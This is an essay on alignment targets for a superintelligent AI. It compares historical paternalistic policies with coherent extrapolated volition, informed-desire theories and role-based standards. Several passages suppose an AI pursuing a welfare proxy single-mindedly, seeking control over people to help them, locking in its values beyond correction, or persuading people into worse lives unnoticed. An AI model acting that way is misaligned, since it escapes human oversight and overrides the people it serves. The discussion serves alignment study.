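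| American sterilisation | Whether a person could have children | Mainly people in institutions | Hardly ever |
| Seat-belt laws | One habit | Everyone in a car | By unfastening the belt, at the risk of a fine |
| Iodised salt in the United States | One ingredient | Anyone who bought it | By buying plain salt |

Seat-belt laws and iodised salt were meant to prevent crash deaths and goitre, narrow aims that most people already shared. But a narrow aim does not make a policy safe. Sterilisation was also a single operation with a single purpose, and officials could easily count the operations, but they had no good measure of whether anyone was better off. Their tests of "feeble-mindedness" were so poor that officials classed a normal schoolgirl as an imbecile.

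Attempts to improve people with a broad aim do not always end badly. Compulsory schooling changes what children know, want and believe, often against their will, and few people would now abolish it. But the children go home in the afternoon, and their parents can usually complain to elected officials. Canada's residential schools had neither safeguard. The federal rules for these schools, adopted in 1953, were four pages long, compared with 91 pages for Manitoba's 1954 law on public schools.

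Measuring results helps only if somebody has to act on them. Bryce measured the deaths of pupils in 1907, but the government could ignore him because the pupils' parents could not remove it from office. Britain's seat-belt law would have expired if Parliament had not voted to renew it, so its supporters had to show that it worked.

It also matters whether the people who make a rule have to live under it. The ministers who introduced seat-belt laws had to wear seat belts, and their families ate iodised salt. Canadian and Australian officials did not send their own children to the institutions they ran for Indigenous children. Tanzanian officials moved few people in some prosperous areas that many senior civil servants came from. Buck's lawyers objected that Virginia's law applied only to people in institutions, and Holmes dismissed such complaints of unequal treatment as "the usual last resort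 of constitutional arguments". Mill's principle would not have protected most of these people, because he made exceptions for children and for societies he thought backward.

These comparisons cannot show which difference between the successes and the failures mattered most, because there are only a few cases and they differ in many ways at once. Reversibility has the clearest value, because it limits the damage whatever caused the mistake.

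### How far the comparison with a superintelligence goes

The deaths in Canada's schools are poor evidence of what a machine that wanted to improve people would do, because it would not necessarily share these officials' motives. It would not want to save money on school meals or give land to friends. A benevolent machine with Canada's resources could have fed the children properly and treated their tuberculosis.

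Good motives would not have removed every harm. Even if Canada's residential schools had been warm, safe and well funded, they would have separated children from their parents and languages. They might even have looked like a success, because pupils who no longer wanted their old way of life would not have complained about losing it. Nyerere's motives were better than those of Canadian officials, and far fewer people seem to have died as a direct result of his actions, but he ended up forcing people from their homes for their own good.

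Bad motives can also develop along the way. Tanzanian officials who began by wanting to help farmers came to want high numbers, because their promotion depended on those numbers. An AI has no career, but if its training rewarded a measure of people's welfare, it could pursue that measure just as single-mindedly. Nyerere thought he could not help farmers while they were scattered, and an AI might likewise want control over people in order to help them.

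A superintelligence would probably know much more than any of these planners. It could examine the soil in every field, consult every farmer, and make a different plan for each of them. That answers much of Scott's argument about local knowledge, which depends on how little an official in the capital can learn. But some knowledge doesn't exist until people try things. A family may find out what it values about living near its fields only after moving away. Knowing more also wouldn't help if the machine's objective were wrong. A machine in Bryce's position could have predicted each death among the children and still judged the schools worthwhile.

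The largest difference between these governments and a superintelligent AI is in people's ability to stop them. The Tanzanian government needed farmers to plant crops, and its plan collapsed when they worked slowly. Canada needed clergy, teachers and police for its residential schools, and it eventually had to answer to judges and voters. Even so, closing the schools took more than a century, and Virginia kept its sterilisation law for 50 years. An AI that could farm, teach and police by itself would not need anyone's cooperation. If it had also locked in its values, later generations could not correct them as later Canadians and Virginians corrected their governments' policies.

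It might not need force either. A persuasive enough machine could have talked Nyerere's farmers into moving, perhaps by building the clinics first. That would have been much better than burning their houses, if what it told them was true and they could still leave. But the burned houses and missing children also made it obvious to later inquiries that something had gone wrong. We can learn little from these cases about a machine that could lead people into a worse life without anyone objecting.

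These attempts do suggest how to treat a machine that offers to improve people's lives. It could begin with a few volunteers, as Nyerere first intended, and let them leave if they disliked the result. Every measure could expire after a few years unless the people living under it voted to keep it, as Parliament voted to keep the seat belt law. Someone other than the machine would have to count the votes and be able to end the measure.

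## Using informed wants or social roles instead

Nyerere and the Canadian officials put their own judgement in place of other people's. A machine could try to avoid that by working out what each person would ask for if they were better informed. For example, it could refuse cherry pie to the man who doesn't know about his allergy and still follow his informed preferences. Some researchers want a bigger change, in which the machine would meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of aiming at people's preferences.

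### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of the first idea in the nineteenth century. In this version, which Heathwood quotes, a person's good is what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The emotional part matters because a man who wants to be famous may know that strangers will photograph his children but have no sense of how that would feel. Sidgwick did not accept the view in the end, but it inspired John Rawls, who identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

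In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts without anyone pressing values on them. A woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her at the age of four might lose her dislike this way. But picturing facts vividly can also distort a desire. A man who pictured every stage of digestion before dinner might stop wanting to eat with his friends without becoming any wiser.

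Informed people also need different things from uninformed ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. This person ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. The philosopher James Griffin made a similar point about caviar. He might want it if he fully appreciated its taste, but he has not acquired the taste, so giving him caviar now would do him no good.

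In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking the informed self for advice instead. On this theory, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want for their actual self. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. Similarly, Griffin's informed self might love caviar but advise the actual Griffin to order something else.

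But an adviser who knows everything may not be kind. Heathwood imagines Griffin's adviser despising the ignorant Griffin he advises and recommending caviar anyway, or even death. The theory would then count whatever he recommended as good for Griffin. A defender could require the adviser to care only about Griffin's well-being, but this would make the theory circular, because it would define a person's well-being as whatever someone who wanted their well-being would want for them.

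Railton's own wording gives some protection, because the adviser has to consider what to want if he were about to be in the actual person's position. That gives him a selfish reason to consider what would suit that person, just as a man who is about to lose his taste for caviar has a selfish reason not to order it. But the adviser could still think that such an ignorant life was not worth living.

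### Comparing every possible life

The adviser also has to know what each possible life would be like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel doubted that one mind could know this. One of his examples is an Amish woman who does not know what other lives are open to her. An adviser who has lived in a big city cannot experience her life as she does, because he knows what she is missing.

Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life as one among thousands may be nothing like living it, and the sudden return of so many memories might drive the adviser mad. Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995. People need some character of their own to appreciate anything, and the traits that let someone appreciate a life of prayer may keep them from appreciating a gambler's life. An adviser without any such traits might not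 appreciate either life.

These doubts matter more for defining well-being than for a machine that only needs to estimate it well. The LessWrong post suggests that the machine could simulate many versions of a person, developed from different ages along different paths, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. Nobody would need amnesia, because each member would live only one life. But no member could compare all the lives, and somebody would have to choose the members. If most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. Detailed simulations might also be conscious, in which case the machine would be creating people just to consult them.

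In the comments on the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life always puts someone in the best position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want a machine to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge the experience by his current values. This works well for heroin, but it is less clear that it works for parenthood, which people may come to value for reasons they could not appreciate beforehand.

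Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a perfect life would think an ordinary person better off dead. Yudkowsky blames this on people's habit of judging things as gains or losses and feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the adviser's life rates 100 and a machine could raise the actual person's life from 50 to 60. The adviser compares 60 with 100 and sees a terrible loss of 40, while the person sees a gain of 10. Yudkowsky would have the machine compare 50 with 60 directly and predict the person's own reaction to the improvement.

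A comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, another post about Sobel's arguments, suggests a way to do without the advisers. If informed people turned out to want things such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and we understood why, we might be able to consult the causes of those wants directly. The designers would then have something very like an objective list, but with a better reason for what was on it.

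### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had already applied a similar idea to all of humanity. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. A person's volition is what they would want after correcting their mistakes. For example, if Fred wants a diamond but chooses the wrong box, his volition is to have the box that contains the diamond.

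| Clause | What it asks the machine to do |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct people's factual mistakes |
| "thought faster" | Predict what they would decide with more time or ability. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Give less weight to traits they would like to lose. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the machine should not count the wish |
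| "had grown up farther together" | Predict how people would develop in each other's company, not alone in a padded cell |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where people's later views depend on decisions they have not made yet |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act where wishes support each other. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent |
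| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Let people exclude desires that they would not want the machine to count |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that |

Yudkowsky meant this procedure as a way of asking what people would want to build next, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. The machine would not necessarily keep governing by it.

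He suggested three measures of how far to trust the answer. *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a woman will want a banana tomorrow, her volition about the banana has spread. *Muddle* is inconsistency. If she would refuse the banana when offered it but complain if nobody offered, her volition is muddled. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She would readily agree with a short-distance result, would need a lot of education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and could not understand a long-distance one.

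Yudkowsky wanted all three to weaken a command to act faster than a warning not to. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the forecasts were too chaotic, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

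The rule for warnings is sensible because a mistaken warning often does less harm than a mistaken command. But designers would have to stop the machine from rewording commands as warnings, since "make everyone live in villages" could become "prevent everyone from living outside villages". Yudkowsky partly deals with this by requiring more agreement for instructions that rule out more of the future, so preventing one narrow outcome needs little agreement, while forcing the world into one needs a great deal. Delay can also do harm, for example when patients die while a machine waits for agreement about a treatment.

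The rule may not last. In a passage he added to the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first version too hard to change, so he thought a strong enough agreement might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. That power would help people escape a bad first design, but it would also let them remove the protection.

### When the actual person objects

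Suppose the machine predicts that humanity, after growing up further, would be horrified by boxing, and so prevents all matches. A boxer who has heard every argument still wants to fight. Yudkowsky would want a human helper to accept her decision, as with Fred, but his machine would only give it some weight and could overrule it.

Yudkowsky expects the machine to give humanity emergency first aid and a few background rules that people could understand, not to optimise each person's life. As people's decisions came closer to their extrapolated volitions, direct votes could take over. The boxer would not have to agree with the machine, since Yudkowsky thinks its answers have no moral authority. These protections make his proposal much milder than what the humanoids do in "With Folded Hands", but the boxer would still be unable to box.

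The machine might also give her no explanation. Yudkowsky guesses that it would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they would start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophy. That worry is reasonable, but without an explanation the boxer couldn't tell a true prediction about her future self from a false one, so she couldn't tell whether the machine had understood her.

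As a final check, the programmers might appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he expects even a good future to contain something that horrifies people today. He writes that if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have been horrified by interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have rejected a future without slavery for that reason. But a judge who ignored all such horror would be useless as a check. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the design would need a judge, and thought one would be hard to set up safely.

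So acting on a person's extrapolated wants is still paternalistic when the actual person objects. But if she really would come to agree, that is a better reason for interfering than a governor's own opinion. The interference is easiest to accept when she can soon check the forecast herself, as Fred can by opening the boxes.

### Who chooses the procedure

The programmers would have to define "knew more" before any machine could find out what people would want the phrase to mean. The order of the steps could also matter. For example, a religious man may wish above all to remain faithful. If the machine first gives him facts that end his belief, he may no longer wish to be faithful. If it first makes him more like the person he wishes to be, he may refuse to consider some of those facts.

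Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices could have enormous effects, and that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results. He argues that programmers should decide as they would want their enemies to decide. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are sincerely afraid of making a terrible mistake. Neither they nor an atheist would want the other to write their own values into a superintelligence, so each might advise the other to include everyone and to allow for being wrong.

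He would also let programmers switch the machine off before its final release, but not steer it. If they disliked the first result, they could try perhaps two other definitions. Choosing among three equally likely results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. This figure doesn't measure how much their choice matters, since one bit is enough to decide between freedom and tyranny.

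A simpler plan would grant each individual's own extrapolated wishes and never let a majority overrule anyone. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it would fix the rules for dividing people's lives and settling conflicts, whereas a collective procedure could later choose to give each individual control. He also worries that a machine that extrapolated only a baby's own wishes might produce a kind of super-infant, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult.

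Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares its supporters to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept a machine that assumed the other's figure, but both could accept one that followed the experimental method. The comparison shows why people with different values might agree on a procedure. But scientists can check a method against new measurements, while nobody can check a prediction about what humanity would think after centuries of reflection until those centuries have passed.

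Arbital also answers the worry that people's wishes might never agree. If nearly everyone wants to survive but people like different pizza toppings, the machine should protect their lives and leave their pizzas alone. Arbital adds that the proposal is much too difficult for a first superintelligence, which should have a limited task instead. Builders should attempt extrapolation only when they are extremely confident that they can make a machine pursue a complicated goal.

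### Wishes to harm others

Learning more may remove many hatreds. A man who wants revenge on his neighbour for poisoning his dog would probably stop wanting it if he learned that the dog had died of old age. But Heathwood sees no reason to think full information must remove every cruel desire; someone who tortures kittens, for example, may already know exactly how much they suffer.

Yudkowsky hopes that kindness will survive the process better than hatred because hatreds tend to cancel out. If two groups each want to harm the other, their wishes conflict, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Hatreds cancel out less well when a large group hates a small one. Yudkowsky considers a case where 80 per cent of people turn out selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He would rely on the off switch to prevent this rather than write a bill of rights into the first version,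 because he thinks that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

Giving more weight to strong feelings protects some minorities. In Arbital's example, a small group of animal-rights activists could outweigh a large majority that has only a mild interest in using animals. But the same weighting could also help people whose strongest wish is cruel.

In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg about one way of combining people's wishes. In this version, representatives of everyone's wishes bargain, and if they reach no agreement, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to put everyone else in hell. Any other dictator would create a future worth 1 to an ordinary person, and hell is worth −100:

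value of failing to agree = (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

An ordinary person would therefore be better off with a future worth nothing than with no agreement. The cruel 1 per cent could demand almost everything in exchange for not creating hell, and the others would have reason to accept. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal.

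A different fallback, such as leaving everyone alone, would remove this particular threat. Designers could also ignore any wish about a person unless it expressed concern for that person or they approved of it. This rule resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and has similar difficulties. It could count a fanatic's wish to punish heretics if he sincerely believed that punishment was good for them. It could also ignore victims' wish to see a thief in court, because the thief would be unlikely to approve. Such rules also limit which wishes count, so the designers would no longer be leaving every question to humanity's extrapolated volition.

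### Giving up preferences as the target

Other researchers think it is a mistake to keep repairing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects four assumptions that often go together.

| Assumption | Alternative |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences | Model people's limited thinking, and the values and reasons behind their preferences |
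| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should do so too | Allow systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but do not rank every possible outcome |
| A machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible | Follow standards suited to the machine's role |
| A machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible | Follow standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on |

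The first assumption appears in a formula that AI researchers often use to infer what people want from what they choose:

chance of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option to the chooser)

The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. The formula for predicting chatbot ratings is the case where β is 1. Suppose tea is worth 2 to a woman and coffee is worth 1. She chooses at random if β is 0, and chooses tea about 95 per cent of the time if it is 3.

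But the formula treats her mistakes as random, and people make systematic ones. Her choices would also fit if coffee were worth 2, tea were worth 1 and β were −1, so that she tended to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out such possibilities. Most of us would dismiss that explanation immediately, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

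The formula also assumes that people can put every option on one scale. Suppose a retired man cannot decide whether to move near his daughter or stay near his choir. If the two options were equal to him, a £100 discount on the removal van should make him choose to move. It probably wouldn't, so he may have no complete ranking for the machine to discover. Informed preferences do not fully solve this, because he could correct a mistake about the price of the flat and might still not know how much being near his choir is worth to him compared with being near his daughter.

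Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore ask what a good assistant would do for him. It would help him understand both choices without pretending to know which was better, respect his decision, and let his values change without manipulating them. It would also consider other people. If someone wanted revenge, it might try to calm them and would refuse to help them hurt anybody.

They argue that developers already train chatbots partly this way without describing it correctly. When a company pays raters to judge whether a reply is truthful, harmless or helpful, it is asking them whether the reply meets a standard rather than whether they would enjoy it. This distinction fits the trouble with GPT-4o, because a thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not that a good assistant would have written it.

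Standards for a role also avoid some of the problems of adding up wants. If most people would enjoy a chatbot that copied copyrighted stories, averaging their preferences would favour copying. A negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto. If most raters miss an antisemitic insult, the people it targets may be better judges of whether it is harmful. Somebody still has to decide who gets a veto or a larger say, but people can at least argue about that decision, whereas averaging can hide it.

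### Richer models of value

A machine must interpret a standard to follow it, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that neither rankings nor ordinary written principles give it enough information to do so. Rankings, such as chatbot ratings, leave out people's reasons, so putting work before family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from a boss's pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction or ignorance, but to do this they need a view about which conditions distort a choice. The same problem arises in defining "informed" preferences.

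Written principles are easier to understand but leave many choices unspecified. Suppose developers tell a chatbot to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, but refusing might help her learn. Edelman and colleagues object that the word "helpful" gives the chatbot no way to choose between them. Their criticism applies more strongly to short slogans than to long documents such as *Claude's Constitution* and the Model Spec.

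They propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and where it comes from. They describe four ways to build one:

- **Limit what counts as a value.** A system might record friendship as part of living well but treat wealth only as a means to other things.
- **Tie it to real practice.** A rule would count as a community's norm only if people there accepted or used it as one.
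- **Test its usefulness.** Honesty helps people in many different situations, whereas a passing fashion does not.
- **Require an improvement.** Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see respect as a broader value that shows when each matters.

In one existing method that combines some of these ideas, researchers used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked people what they would pay attention to when choosing how to answer her. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that the reply should be kind and should support her. Asking them to rank replies would probably have split them between recommending the abortion and recommending against it, and an open question might have produced political slogans.

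That agreement is valuable, but it does not settle every case. If the girl asks for the address of a clinic, the machine must either give it or not. A thick model can explain the disagreement better than a ranking can, but it may not resolve it.

The designers also influence the result by deciding what may count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without telling them what to say. But a grammar that treats wealth only as a means gives people no way to say that wealth is worth having for its own sake. They would answer that every method involves such choices and that theirs makes them easier to see. They admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

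The "full stack" in the title refers to institutions as well as machines. A user may want real connection with friends, but a social network measures this as time on the site, its managers count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. A better model of the user's values would not help much if the company still earned more by ignoring it. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to change markets and regulation along with AI, which is far harder than changing one company's training method.

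### A role with no human precedent

People have a fairly good idea of what a good assistant or doctor does, but no one has ever had the role of a superintelligence. Existing standards may not transfer to it, because they depend on the limits of the people who follow them. A lawyer can argue for one side because the other side has a lawyer too. If the same superintelligence advised both sides, loyalty to each client would mean something different. A doctor keeps the secrets of a few thousand patients at most, but a machine that kept everyone's secrets could use them to influence an election without revealing them.

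Existing roles can also have terrible standards. Many of the American doctors who sterilised people were doing what respected colleagues thought a good doctor should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a standard needs the agreement of those affected, not just of the profession. Carrie Buck and the parents of pupils at Canada's residential schools would have refused. Requiring such agreement is better than copying existing roles, but only if powerless people get a say.

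Their main answer is to avoid creating the unprecedented role by having many AI systems with different jobs, such as assistants that follow one set of standards and self-driving cars that obey the rules of the road. They doubt that anyone could build a single machine to satisfy all of humanity's preferences. Finding the best plan for a whole economy may take an impossible amount of computing, and companies and governments have little incentive to build a machine that serves everyone equally. Those are good reasons to doubt a perfect central planner. But a superintelligence could become more powerful than every institution around it without a perfect plan, and separate systems might cooperate in ways their users did not intend.

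People have written standards for new roles before. Air traffic control became a job only after aeroplanes were invented, and its rules developed through experience, including crashes. AI standards could likewise begin with narrow jobs and change as people discovered problems. This is harder with a superintelligent AI, because people might be unable to correct it after its first serious mistake. The early rules would therefore have to limit its power as well as describe good service.

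The people affected may not agree on those rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people should find it easier to agree on a few standards than on how to rank every outcome, which seems right. A religious conservative and a liberal atheist can both want a rule against AI systems that seize power, even if they agree on little else. If a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can use different ones. Systems that affect everybody are more difficult, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards for them.

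They also suggest that a machine could follow the rules people *would* agree to if they bargained, since people cannot negotiate about every situation in advance. A considerate neighbour follows such a rule by not drilling at midnight, even though nobody has held a meeting about it. But if a superintelligence predicted what humanity would agree to about the superintelligence's powers, it would be close to extrapolating humanity's volition again, and somebody would have to choose who the imaginary bargainers were and what they knew. Hypothetical agreement is safer for filling small gaps in rules that people have actually accepted, especially if they can review and change the result.
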